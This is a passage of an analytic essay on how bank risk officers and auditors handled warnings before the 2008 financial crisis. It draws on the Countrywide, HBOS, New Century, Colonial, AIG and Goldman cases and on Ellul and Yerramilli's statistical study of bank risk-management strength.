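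McMurray took his concerns to senior executives. In a 2005 e-mail, he told David Sambol, later Countrywide's president, that the company was "clearly out on the 'frontier' in many areas", as quoted in International Business Times' *Countrywide exec warned about mortgage risks*. The strategy continued. In June 2009 the SEC sued Sambol, co-founder Angelo Mozilo and the former chief financial officer for fraud, alleging that Countrywide had hidden McMurray's concerns from investors. It also accused Mozilo of insider trading over share sales in 2006 and 2007 that earned him more than $139 million. All three settled in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing. By then McMurray was chief risk officer of the Federal Home Loan Bank of Seattle, so his warnings do not seem to have ended his career.

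The evidence here is better in one way than the evidence from WaMu. The case rests on e-mails McMurray wrote years before the lawsuit, and he declined to comment when it became public, so he was not trying to improve his own reputation. But to prove fraud, the SEC had to show that the executives knew how risky their loans were, and warnings they had ignored from their risk officer were ideal evidence of that. McMurray's name appears 31 times in the complaint, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Since the SEC was trying to win a lawsuit, it was unlikely to dwell on occasions when executives took his advice.

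### Moore at HBOS, and the auditor who cleared the bank

HBOS, the British bank formed from Halifax and Bank of Scotland, ran out of money in October 2008. It borrowed emergency funds from the Bank of England, and Lloyds TSB took it over. Paul Moore had been its head of group regulatory risk, a narrower job than CRO, in which he made sure the bank obeyed its regulators. In a memorandum to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, reprinted in full in Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure* (2009), Moore described what happened when he challenged the bank's management.

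Moore thought HBOS was growing too fast and had a culture that discouraged challenge. StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* quotes him as writing, "I told the board they ought to slow down." He compared his job to trying to slow an oil tanker from a rowing boat. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore maintained that the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004, after Moore presented his research to the audit committee. Crosby's account was that the bank had made the post redundant. Moore replied that this was impossible, because regulators required a bank to have someone in the role.

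HBOS then asked KPMG to examine Moore's allegations, and KPMG cleared the bank. It found that Moore had not lost his post for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, so it was investigating a client that paid it every year. If it had found that HBOS fired people for raising concerns, it would have had to ask whether its audit team could still trust what management told them. A firm with no other business at HBOS could have reached the same conclusion, and more people would have believed it.

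Andy Hornby, who had succeeded Crosby as chief executive of HBOS, and Lord Stevenson, its former chairman, appeared before MPs on 10 February 2009 (Treasury Committee, *Oral Evidence*, 2009). Property Week reported that both denied Moore's claims. Within days, Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator that supervised HBOS.

KPMG's finding about why Moore left did not settle whether he was right about the bank. Even if Crosby had good reasons for replacing him, the FSA shared Moore's view that risk staff had too little power. It had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002, and an outside review by PricewaterhouseCoopers had confirmed them. In December 2004, a month after the date Moore gave for his dismissal, the FSA still thought that the group risk function had too little influence over the business.

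Moore's warnings are less convincing as a forecast of how HBOS would fail. According to Property Week, much of his evidence concerned pressure on staff to sell products such as corporate bond funds and credit insurance to customers who did not understand or need them. The largest losses came from the corporate, international and treasury divisions. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that these losses would have made HBOS insolvent on their own, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013). Moore's broader complaint about growth and the lack of challenge fits the outcome better. In *The failure of HBOS plc*, the British regulators FCA and PRA concluded that the board had not created a culture that balanced risk against return and knew too little about banking.

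City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that Moore told the parliamentary commission some colleagues had behaved in a threatening way towards risk and compliance staff. He also objected that warnings about growth went to the executives responsible for delivering it. WaMu's management used the same arrangement to cut Cathcart off from the board.

### Banks that reduced their risk in time

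Other banks faced the same mortgage market and lost less. Financial supervisors from five countries compared a sample of large international firms in late 2007 and published their findings in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). Most of the losses came from large holdings of securities built on American subprime mortgages. Investment Executive reported that some firms had deliberately kept huge amounts of the safest layer of CDOs without understanding the risks.

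The firms that coped best shared information more widely and were more rigorous in valuing their holdings themselves, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices*. They also managed their borrowing, capital and balance sheets more effectively, and their risk management responded faster to events. Valuation independent of the trading desk matters because the desk has a motive to overvalue what it owns. If the desk also supplies the prices, a risk officer who suspects a loss must first argue that the loss exists.

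At Goldman Sachs, market prices prompted a decision. In mid-2006 the firm held billions of dollars of investments that would lose money if subprime mortgages did badly. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in September the head of the mortgage department, Dan Sparks, and his superior began meeting traders to discuss whether to get out or "double down". In December the department lost money ten trading days in a row. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, read the profit and loss figures every day and treated them as a measure of risk. He called a meeting on 14 December, according to Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months*.

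Viniar brought together the mortgage traders, their senior managers, and staff from the firm's independent control and risk groups, and they went through the positions in detail. In written testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Viniar said the group did not reach a definite view of where the housing market was going. But the recent losses and volatility worried them enough to get "closer to home", meaning to reduce the firm's exposure. The next day Sparks told the mortgage team to shrink its stock of risky loans and close out losing bets on rising house prices.

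After reaching a neutral position, Goldman went on to bet against mortgages, and by February 2007 this bet had reached about $10 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised the firm for putting its own interests ahead of its clients'. But Goldman's risk measures could also restrain a bet that was making money. In August 2007 its value at risk hit a record $165 million. Gary Cohn, the firm's president, told the mortgage department's managers that they had to bring it down immediately and that there was no room for debate. Just over a week later the department made a $400 million trade that reduced its bet.

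### What differed between the banks

These risk officers could get a hearing, but the people who heard them were free to carry on as before, so access to the chief executive does not explain much by itself. Vanasek dealt with Killinger and the board frequently, and Killinger agreed with him about the bubble. Cathcart reported to the board regularly until management took him off the agenda. Moore reached HBOS's audit committee. Andrukonis's chief executive at Freddie Mac knew his concerns and fired him anyway.

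Rank seems to have mattered more, though mainly because of the authority that came with it. Goldman's chief financial officer called the December meeting, and its president demanded a cut in August. The mortgage department quickly complied with both. At WaMu, the most senior risk officer wrote policies, but managers in the mortgage business approved exceptions to them.

The individual cases offer less evidence about pay. Vanasek blamed WaMu's pay system for rewarding loan officers by the number of loans they made, with little regard for quality. That would have made his job harder whatever he was paid. Studies that compare many firms are better suited to showing whether better-paid CROs restrained their banks more.

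Daily pricing gave Goldman a warning that did not depend on anyone's courage or foresight. Traders and risk staff could all see ten days of losses without having to agree on a forecast. WaMu had no equivalent. Its loans could take years to default, and investors were paying the most for the riskiest ones, which encouraged it to make more of them. Good pricing would have helped WaMu little in 2004, when Vanasek wrote his memo, because it helps a bank react quickly once a market turns but does not show when the whole market is wrong.

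The revenue pressure was also different. Vanasek was asking WaMu to give up its most profitable business while profits were still rising. Viniar called his meeting when the mortgage positions were already losing money, so cutting them meant giving up a hoped-for recovery rather than steady income. Sparks and his superior had been questioning the positions for three months, and nothing in Viniar's testimony suggests that risk staff had to overrule anyone. The December decision is good evidence that Goldman noticed trouble early and acted on it, but weak evidence that its risk staff could have stopped a profitable business that the firm's leaders wanted to keep. The August episode is stronger evidence of that, but there too the president favored caution.

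### Why the record is full of ignored warnings

Official inquiries usually begin with a failure, so they can miss risk officers whose objections worked. Suppose chief risk officers object to mortgage lending at twenty banks. At twelve, management listens and the bank survives. At eight, management carries on and the bank fails. An inquiry into the failures would find only the eight officers whom management ignored, although most objections had worked. The real proportions are unknown, so the cases of Vanasek, Cathcart, McMurray and Moore can show how management overrules a risk officer but not how often.

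The choice of witnesses adds to the problem. At its hearing *Subprime Lending and Securitization and Government-Sponsored Enterprises (GSEs)*, which began on 7 April 2010, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called Richard Bowen, a former chief underwriter in Citigroup's mortgage business, and Patricia Lindsay, a former vice president for corporate risk at New Century. Citigroup had needed a government rescue, and New Century, a subprime lender, had gone bankrupt in 2007. Bowen checked loans for a business unit and was not a CRO. Both were sensible people to ask about what went wrong, but they could not tell the commission how often risk managers at healthy banks had quietly talked executives out of deals.

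Officers who lost their jobs also had good reasons to emphasise their warnings, so documents from the time count for more than their testimony. Vanasek's 2004 memo and McMurray's e-mails show that both men noticed the danger and objected. The evidence for Cathcart's exclusion from meetings and for what Moore told the HBOS board is mostly their own testimony, although the FSA's criticisms of HBOS support part of Moore's account. Documents can also count against an officer. In their statements, Cathcart did not mention the e-mail about delaying the stricter affordability test, and Vanasek did not mention the fraud figures he received.

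The supervisors' comparison is more balanced because it included banks that did well. But they judged how well each firm was run after learning which ones had lost money, and that knowledge could easily have led them to see good communication at firms that had avoided disaster. They were also writing in March 2008, six months before the worst of the crisis.

Risk officers who never saw the danger are probably underrepresented too, since they had no warnings to describe and little reason to volunteer. They appear mainly in supervisors' notes. Minutes of a 2007 meeting of senior supervisors, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used at its hearings, describe a firm where senior management, the business side and the risk managers all underestimated the danger in its leveraged loans and in the CDO layers it had kept. At UBS, too, the risk function made the same mistake as the rest of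 the bank.

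## What official inquiries and courts found about auditors at other banks

Risk officers who objected left memos and e-mails, but auditors usually publish only a one-page report in standard wording. Only the audit firm, the client's audit committee and sometimes a regulator know what arguments came before it. The best evidence about auditors therefore comes from a few failed firms where investigators obtained the audit papers or questioned the people involved.

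### Clean opinions before failures

The general charge against auditors is that they approved banks' accounts shortly before the banks collapsed. In *Financial crisis and the silence of the auditors* (2009), Prem Sikka, a British accounting professor, listed troubled financial firms with their auditors and the dates of their last audit reports. He noted that many of the firms sought state support shortly after receiving an unqualified opinion. Deloitte signed Bear Stearns's accounts on 28 January 2008, and the bank needed a rescue by 14 March. Ernst & Young signed Lehman's accounts, also on 28 January, 33 weeks before the bankruptcy. At Thornburg Mortgage, an American lender, KPMG signed on 27 February 2008 and withdrew its opinion within a week.

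Almost every listed company gets an unqualified opinion, so almost every company that fails will have had one, and this list alone doesn't show that the auditors were careless. The more useful questions are whether the accounts were wrong when the auditor signed them and whether the auditor had reason to know. The UK Government's *Government Memorandum of Evidence* (2010) cites a classic work on auditing to argue that audits work best in honest firms and stable markets. It concludes that audits cannot protect an economy against systemic risk and give only limited protection against fraud when senior managers collude.

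### The House of Lords inquiry

The government had written that memorandum for a parliamentary inquiry into the "Big Four" audit firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). All but Ernst & Young audited large British banks. *Auditors* (2011), the inquiry's report by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, records how the heads of the firms defended themselves. John Connolly of Deloitte denied that audit had failed. John Griffith-Jones of KPMG said that an auditor's main job was to count the score at the end of the period, and that a company with leverage of 100 would get the same audit report as one with none. Ian Powell of PwC said that examining a client's business model was a job for management. The committee accepted that the firms might have done their duty in the strict legal sense, but called the defence "disconcertingly complacent".

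The committee's main example was Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. Its share of net British mortgage lending rose from 11.2 percent in 2004 to 18.9 percent in the first half of 2007. PwC told the committee that when it finished the 2006 audit, the bank had a history of profits and ready access to funds, and nothing suggested a material uncertainty about its survival. The committee was "astonished" that PwC had missed such an obvious warning. It had more sympathy for the auditors of other banks, because seeing trouble coming in those banks' 2006 accounts would have taken unusual foresight.

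The accounts for 2007 were harder to defend, because by then the markets that banks borrowed from had seized up. The audit firms replied that banks other than Northern Rock were still managing to borrow, and that conditions seemed to be easing when the banks published their results in February 2008. The committee thought a going-concern qualification was "clearly warranted in several cases", but it did not say which.

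KPMG explained that a bank is a going concern only as long as people have confidence in it. A published warning could therefore start the run it warned about. The committee acknowledged that this might make an auditor reluctant to qualify a bank's accounts, even when the same problem at another kind of company would justify doing so.

In November 2008 Griffith-Jones wrote to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and on 16 December all four audit firms met Lord Myners, the financial services minister. Connolly testified that the banks would be going concerns only if the government supported them, and that the auditors would otherwise have given a different opinion. Myners confirmed in writing that the government would do whatever was necessary to maintain financial stability, and the auditors then signed their opinions. Accountancy Age's *Banks and their auditors* (2010) called the meeting secret,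 although the committee found that a newspaper had reported it in January 2009.

The episode shows how much power the auditors had when they acted together, but they used it to get a commitment from the Treasury rather than to make banks change anything. Some banks disclosed how much they depended on the state, and the accounts of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), for example, referred explicitly to government support. The committee still objected to the reasoning, because it thought auditors should never treat a bailout as decisive when judging whether a bank can survive.

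Auditors could also have warned the banks' supervisor in private, which would not have started a run. A 1987 law protected auditors from legal action if they passed on confidential information about a bank to help its supervision. Regular meetings followed but lapsed after the FSA took over supervision from the Bank of England in 1997. In 2006 the FSA did not meet the auditors of Northern Rock or HBOS, and it met RBS's auditor once. In 2007 it met each bank's auditor once. The committee called this a "dereliction of duty" by auditors and regulators alike. PwC did tell the FSA on 11 September 2007 that it was worried about Northern Rock's survival, but the bank asked for emergency funding two days later.

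The inquiry found little direct evidence that auditors had given way to protect their fees. Britain's 100 largest listed companies kept the same auditor for 48 years on average, so each was a valuable client but rarely carried out a threat to leave. A large British bank had only three firms to choose from. The committee reasoned that such large firms should be able to stand up to banks, and was disappointed with the results. The government saw no evidence of systematic problems with auditors' independence, though it cited research suggesting that when results are poor, auditors find it hard to resist the managers who choose and pay them.

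According to the government's memorandum, auditors conceded that audit reports could be more informative but worried that saying more would expose their firms to more lawsuits.

### New Century and the repurchase reserve

An American case offers much better evidence of pressure. New Century, the country's second largest subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. The court appointed Michael Missal, a lawyer, to examine the company's accounts, and its auditor, KPMG, had to give him almost two million pages of documents. An auditing textbook's case study, *New Century Financial Corporation*, quotes his report at length.

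New Century sold most of its loans to investors, who could make it buy some of them back if too many borrowers defaulted. When it bought loans back, it also had to pay the investors the interest the borrowers had missed, and the loans were worth less than it paid for them. It kept a reserve to cover these losses. For example, if it expected to buy back $100 million of loans and resell them for $80 million, it needed a reserve of $20 million, plus the missed interest.

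New Century made three mistakes in calculating the reserve. It counted only loans sold in the previous 90 days, although its records showed that it was buying back loans up to three years after selling them. It left out the missed interest. And in 2006 it stopped counting expected losses on loans it had already bought back, so in the example the $20 million would have been dropped from the reserve as soon as New Century bought the loans back, before it had resold any.

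Missal estimated that these and related errors inflated pre-tax profit by about $64 million, or 14.3 percent, in 2005 and by about $200 million, or 59 percent, in the first three quarters of 2006. New Century reported a profit of $63.5 million for the third quarter of 2006 when it should have reported a loss, according to The D&O Diary's *New Century Examiner's Report Faults KPMG, Company Officials* (2008).

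KPMG had good reason to look closely at the reserve, which shrank in 2005 even though New Century bought back $332 million of loans that year, up from $135 million the year before. KPMG recorded the increase in buybacks in its own papers but did no extra testing. It also noticed that New Century had no written policy for calculating the reserve, but judged the flaw inconsequential and did not report it to the audit committee (Hamilton 2008). New Century's management later classed its controls over the reserve as a material weakness.

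KPMG's audit team at New Century was in a weak position from the start. Almost all of its members were new to the client in 2005. New Century's audit committee thought the lead partner, John Donovan, knew too little about mortgages, and it considered replacing KPMG when the firm refused to assign someone else. New Century's controller, a former KPMG employee, often berated Donovan and his senior manager, Mark Kim.

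In March 2006 two KPMG specialists in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) refused to approve that part of the accounts because New Century had not given them the documents they needed. Hours before the filing deadline, Donovan wrote to one of them, "The client thinks we are done." A senior partner in New York told Donovan to sign without the specialists' approval, and they could only record their disagreement in the audit papers. When the documents arrived a month later, they showed an error of several million dollars, which KPMG judged too small to require correction.

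The audit committee was furious that the accounts had almost been late. Its members reportedly yelled at Donovan and Kim the next day, and the committee put off deciding whether to keep KPMG. Fearing that KPMG would lose the client, Donovan promised that "a situation like this will never happen again", and the committee reappointed the firm. Congress had given audit committees power over auditors partly to protect auditors from management, but this committee punished its auditor for holding up the accounts. At least one member might have listened to a complaint about the figures, though. A few months earlier, Richard Zona, a former Ernst & Young partner, had written in a draft resignation letter that management's wish to release loan-loss reserves "smacked of earnings manipulation".

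KPMG's part in the 2006 change to the reserve is even more damaging. New Century's controller said Kim had recommended it. Kim could not clearly remember doing so, but Missal concluded that someone at KPMG "almost certainly" had. He suggested that after the row the auditors may have become less sceptical and tried to be helpful. That is speculation about motive, but Calculated Risk's *New Century’s Improper Accounting* (2008) quotes an interview in which Missal described e-mails from the lead partner about the risk that New Century would replace KPMG.

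The two specialists objected to a problem they found, and their firm overruled them. The rest of the team saw the rise in repurchases but did not challenge the reserve or warn the audit committee. Taj Bindra, who joined from Washington Mutual as chief financial officer in November 2006, got the error corrected. He asked why the reserve was so low, Missal said in *New Century Double Trouble* (2008), an interview with CFO.com. Bindra also asked KPMG to confirm in writing that the reserve was right, and it refused. New Century admitted the errors in February 2007. KPMG considered a going-concern warning in March but resigned before giving an opinion.

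KPMG called Missal's report one-sided and pointed out that the court had asked him to look for possible lawsuits. Missal did not find enough evidence that New Century had deliberately manipulated its earnings. When New Century's bankruptcy trustee sued, KPMG replied that "This was a business failure, not an accounting issue", according to ProPublica's *Audit Checks Uncover Weakness in Lender Loss Reserves*. The loans would have gone bad regardless of the accounting, but lenders and shareholders relied on the reported profits, and they would have learned about New Century's losses several months earlier if the accounts had been accurate.

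### HBOS and the limits of the regulator's investigation

KPMG also audited HBOS and had cleared the bank over its treatment of the risk officer Paul Moore. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, decided in 2013 not to investigate the audits but took the matter up again in 2016 under heavy political pressure, the pensions magazine IPE reported. It dropped the case in September 2017.

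The FRC's *Closure of investigation into KPMG’s audit of HBOS plc* (2017) says there was no realistic prospect that a tribunal would find that KPMG's work fell "significantly short" of what could reasonably be expected. KPMG had considered whether HBOS could keep funding itself and accepted management's view that it could. HBOS did not expect markets to get worse, and the FRC thought neither the bank's judgment nor KPMG's was unreasonable on the evidence available in February 2008. Nobody had anticipated the extreme conditions of that October.

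The House of Lords committee had been much harsher about the same year's audits. But the FRC is the better guide to whether KPMG broke professional standards, because it investigated one audit in detail with help from outside experts, while the committee relied mainly on testimony about the whole industry. A weakness of the FRC's test is that if every bank auditor made the same optimistic assumption, none of them fell far short of what people expected of an auditor at the time. The committee was asking whether those expectations were too low.

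The investigation also covered only the going-concern judgment for 2007, not the bad loans behind HBOS's worst losses. The FRC had separately reviewed KPMG's work on the corporate division's loan-loss provisions (FRC, 2015), and it left those provisions out of the 2017 decision.

City A.M.'s *Audit watchdog ‘whitewashed’ my HBOS evidence, says whistleblower* reports that Rob Kennedy, who had helped calculate those provisions at HBOS, contacted the FRC in 2017. He said that senior managers had sharply cut the figure the bank's model produced, and that the regulator had dismissed his concerns. If he is right, his complaint is mainly about the managers. It would count against KPMG only if the auditors accepted the lower figure without good reason. They could have had one, because the accounting rules did not let banks set money aside for losses they only expected. James Vanasek had complained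 about a similar restriction at Washington Mutual.

KPMG considered the right question about funding but, like most of the industry, got the answer wrong. It had no objection to raise, so we learn little about how it would have handled pressure. The provisions would be a better test, since a bank that wants to report higher profits has a reason to keep them low. In November 2017 the FRC (2017) published a fuller report on its work, after conceding that it could have explained its decisions better.

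### Colonial Bank and the worthless mortgages

At Colonial Bank in Alabama, PwC missed a fraud of about $2 billion. Colonial's largest customer was Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a mortgage lender that sold it home loans. Some of the bank's employees helped the lender's chairman, Lee Farkas, get Colonial to pay for mortgages that Accounting and Business' *Professional liability* (2018) describes as "fake (or, more precisely, real but valueless)". Colonial failed in 2009.

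The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and takes charge of failed banks, sued PwC. Federal judge Barbara Rothstein found the firm negligent in December 2017 and ordered it to pay $625 million in July 2018. She held that PwC had not designed its audits for 2003 to 2005 and 2008 to detect fraud, and had not gathered enough evidence to sign its reports for those years, according to Accounting Today's *PwC ordered to pay $625M in damages over bank’s audit*.

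PwC answered that numerous Colonial employees had interfered with its audits. The judge herself had found this, and had refused to award damages to Colonial's parent company because of it. Courts often treat employees' acts as their company's own, and a company that took part in a fraud can hardly blame its auditor for missing it. An earlier ruling had exempted the FDIC from that defence. PwC called the ruling novel and planned to appeal, and a lawyer quoted in Legal Newsline's *Judge finds PwC liable to FDIC* expected PwC to win. No appeals court decided the question, because PwC agreed to pay $335 million, as the FDIC (2019) announced in March 2019.

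A judge reached this finding after a trial, so it carries more weight than a settlement or an examiner's opinion. Deitch and Skibell's *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup* calls it a rare loss for an audit firm in a case about fraud from the crisis years. But the judge found that PwC was careless, not that it gave in to its client. PwC failed at the first of the four steps, so it never had to choose between raising an objection and siding with its client.

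### PwC's objection at AIG

PwC did much better at American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer. AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold banks almost $80 billion of protection on the safest layers of CDOs. It did this through credit default swaps, in which AIG promised to cover losses on a security in return for a regular fee. Under many of these contracts, AIG also had to hand over collateral if the security fell in price. A lower valuation could therefore drain AIG's cash as well as reduce its profits, long before anyone defaulted.

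Joseph St. Denis, a former SEC accountant, joined the subsidiary in 2006 to oversee its accounting policy. In an October 2008 letter to the House of Representatives' oversight committee, he wrote that he was alarmed to learn in September 2007 that a trading partner was demanding collateral. Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told St. Denis that he had deliberately kept him away from valuing the swaps, saying, "I was concerned that you would pollute the process." St. Denis resigned on 1 October 2007.

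Two months later, on 29 November 2007, PwC raised its own concerns at a meeting with AIG's top executives, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. They discussed AIG's dispute with Goldman Sachs, which valued the protected securities far lower than AIG did, and PwC warned that AIG could have a material weakness in how it managed these risks. On 5 December AIG told investors that the swaps had lost about $1.5 billion in value. Its chief executive, Martin Sullivan, praised the firm's risk management and did not mention PwC's warning.

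The loss looked that small because AIG had subtracted $3.6 billion from it, arguing that its swaps had lost less value than the securities they protected. PwC decided that AIG could not support this adjustment with market evidence. In early February 2008 the auditors told AIG's chairman, Robert Willumstad, that the adjustment was improper and took the matter to the audit committee. On 11 February AIG dropped the adjustment and announced that PwC had found a material weakness. The estimated loss rose to about $5 billion, and AIG's shares fell 12 percent that day. When AIG published its annual accounts later that month, PwC gave an unqualified opinion on the corrected figures and an adverse opinion on the firm's financial controls. By the end of 2007 the swaps had lost about $11.5 billion.

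PwC therefore took all four steps: it noticed the problem, objected to management, went to the board and got the figures changed, even though AIG was a very large client. Cassano could exclude St. Denis, who had also noticed the problem, but nobody at AIG could exclude PwC because the company needed its signature by the end of February.

It also helped that Goldman's collateral demands gave PwC an outside price to compare with AIG's. KPMG had no such price at New Century. Investors were also already suing PwC over AIG's accounts from before an accounting scandal in 2005, so the firm had a recent reminder that staying silent could lead to lawsuits.

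But PwC acted late. Ten weeks passed between its warning to the executives and AIG's announcement, during which investors relied on a loss figure that was much too low. The subsidiary had largely stopped selling this kind of protection in early 2006, so by the time PwC objected, AIG had already taken on the risk and could only report it properly. AIG raised $20 billion of new capital in May 2008, but it still held most of the swaps in September, when the Federal Reserve had to lend it $85 billion.

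### When business risk was the auditor's concern

Griffith-Jones and Powell were right that an auditor does not decide how much risk a bank should take. That is a fair defence against much of the House of Lords committee's criticism of PwC over Northern Rock, since rapid growth funded by market borrowing can be reckless without making the accounts wrong. But the defence does not extend to PwC's going-concern judgment, since Northern Rock needed emergency funding about eight months after PwC finished its audit. PwC could reasonably say that it had not foreseen the closure of the markets, but assessing how the bank would pay its debts was still part of its job.

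The limits of an audit don't excuse KPMG's work at New Century either. KPMG did not have to judge whether subprime lending was wise to see that a reserve was shrinking while repurchases more than doubled. At Colonial, PwC had to establish that the mortgages on the bank's books were real and worth something, which is one of the most basic tasks in an audit. Deception by the bank's staff is a better excuse for PwC, but Rothstein did not think it was good enough.

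PwC's work at AIG shows how an auditor can uncover a risk by examining the accounts. PwC asked whether AIG could value the swaps it had sold, which did not require an opinion on whether AIG should have sold them. From the answer, investors learned that AIG did not properly understand one of its largest risks. Auditors can also bring risks to light through disclosure. The banking inquiry held by Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, accepted that audits have limits, but noted that until 2007 the published accounts of the banks it examined gave little detail about their concentrations of large loans. Their auditors could have pressed for more detail without telling any bank whom to lend to.

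## Statistical studies of risk officers across many banks

The inquiries mostly examined banks that had failed, so they can't show how often a risk officer's objections worked. A sample of most large banks, sound and unsound, is better for this. Researchers can also score each bank's risk function from documents it published before the crisis, which leaves less room for hindsight. But company filings give the CRO's title and sometimes pay, not whether the CRO ever objected to anything. Statistical studies can therefore show only whether banks with a certain kind of CRO ended up with different risks or losses, and can't follow a CRO through the four steps of resistance.

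### Measuring the strength of a risk function

Ellul and Yerramilli published the final version of their study in 2013. It covers 72 listed American bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks), which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and shareholder documents to build a Risk Management Index for each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009.

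The index has six parts. Four concern the CRO: whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether at least one of its independent directors has worked in banking or finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. The researchers set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to parts that tend to vary together, so they did not have to judge the relative importance of each part themselves.

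Half of the scores lay between 0.4 and 0.8. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, and JPMorgan had 1.18. Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, had 0.48, and Corus Bankshares, whose bank failed in 2009, had the lowest score, 0.14. The scores were far from a perfect match with later events. Wachovia had a fairly high score, 0.83, but had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

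A bank's formal structure can also be hard to interpret. American Banker reported that JPMorgan's CRO retired at the end of 2006 and that the chief executive, James Dimon, temporarily took over the job. This could have weakened risk control, because nobody independent was in charge of it, or strengthened it, because the most powerful person at the bank was paying attention to it.

By 2006, 96 percent of the banks had a CRO, up from 40 percent in 1994. (The count includes officers with other titles, such as chief credit officer, if they were responsible for risk across the whole company.) But only 57 percent had a CRO who was an executive officer, and only 30 percent had one among the five best-paid executives. Because nearly every bank had a CRO just before the crisis, differences in the index came almost entirely from the CRO's standing and the quality of the risk committee.

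### How banks with strong risk functions fared in the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's average index for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008, allowing for differences in size, capital, funding and existing bad loans. Banks with a higher index did better. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical gap between banks, was associated with profits relative to assets 89 percent above the average for those two years. The percentage is large because average profits had almost disappeared. The study's estimates imply a difference of about half a percentage point, or roughly $500 million a year at a bank with $100 billion of assets. Bad loans were lower by a similar amount, and the annual return on the bank's shares was about 9 percentage points higher.

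The study's main measure of danger is "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). From 1995 to 2010, the average fall on such days was 4.7 percent. In the crisis years, a bank with an index one standard deviation higher had about 11 percent less tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact size of such estimates, since banks could differ in ways the comparison did not capture.

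The index combines the CRO's power with the quality of the risk committee. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) separated the two in *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”* by including the CRO's relative pay and the committee's quality in the same comparison.

| Outcome in 2007 and 2008 | Higher overall index | Higher relative pay for the CRO | Better risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
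| Profit relative to assets | Higher | Higher | No clear link |
| Bad loans | Lower | No clear link | Lower |
| Return on the bank's shares | Higher | No clear link | Higher |
| Tail risk | Lower | No clear link | Lower (weak evidence) |
| Mortgage-backed securities held | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Derivatives held for trading | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

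For most outcomes, the committee seems to have mattered more than the CRO's pay. This fits the cases of Cathcart and Moore, who needed directors able to understand a warning and willing to act on it. But the pay measure is rough, because American companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. For the other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest. A CRO who earned far less would look almost as powerful as one who just missed the top five, and such errors could easily hide a real effect of pay.

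Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) propose a theory in which bank risk committees benefit shareholders even when they do not reduce risk. If they are right, a bank's tail risk alone is not enough to judge whether its committee did its job.

In their 2010 working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with a high index traded fewer derivatives and held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities, those without backing from a government-sponsored company. In the final version, the link with mortgage-backed securities disappears after adjusting for the disproportionate holdings of the very largest banks, and there is no reliable link with derivatives. The study therefore does not show that a strong risk function kept a bank away from the securities that did the most damage. The evidence is better for ordinary lending, where banks with strong risk functions had fewer bad loans.

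Most of the firms in the sample were commercial banks, so the researchers added ten other financial firms, including Lehman, Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs. With these firms included, a higher index was still associated with better share returns and lower tail risk during the crisis, but no longer with higher profits. Ten firms, some of them mainly asset managers, are too few to establish that the same pattern held among investment banks.

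### Did cautious banks simply choose strong risk officers?

A cautious chief executive might both avoid dangerous loans and hire a respected CRO. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the CRO never changed a decision. The opposite bias is also possible, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to build a strong risk function. Comparing banks with strong and weak risk functions would then understate how much CROs helped.

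To find out which was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after Russia's financial crisis in 1998, when many bank shares plunged. Banks that had the most tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. So a lasting difference in culture probably explains part of the pattern. Ellul and Yerramilli cite other research in which the institutions that did worst in 1998 were among the worst performers again in 2007 and 2008.

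They therefore compared each bank with itself over time. If a bank has always been cautious, its caution cannot explain why its risk fell after its risk function became stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 13 percent less tail risk the following year, versus 5 percent when they compared different banks. But the main version of the index recalculates the weights of its six parts every year. When they kept the weights fixed, the estimated effect fell by half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

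Comparing a bank with itself over time can still mislead, because a new chief executive might cut risk and promote the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the strength of a bank's risk function but should have no other connection with its risk. They calculated how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, and used this to predict each bank's index in later years. The other banks' choices predict how a bank's risk function developed but have little connection with its private attitude to risk.

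Banks with a higher predicted index again had lower tail risk, both in the crisis and over the decade, though the evidence was weaker than in the simple comparisons. The method also assumes that no other change shared by banks of similar size affected their risk, which is hard to verify. A further test, which accounted for each bank's past risk, gave an implausibly large effect, with a typical improvement in the index removing more than half of average tail risk.

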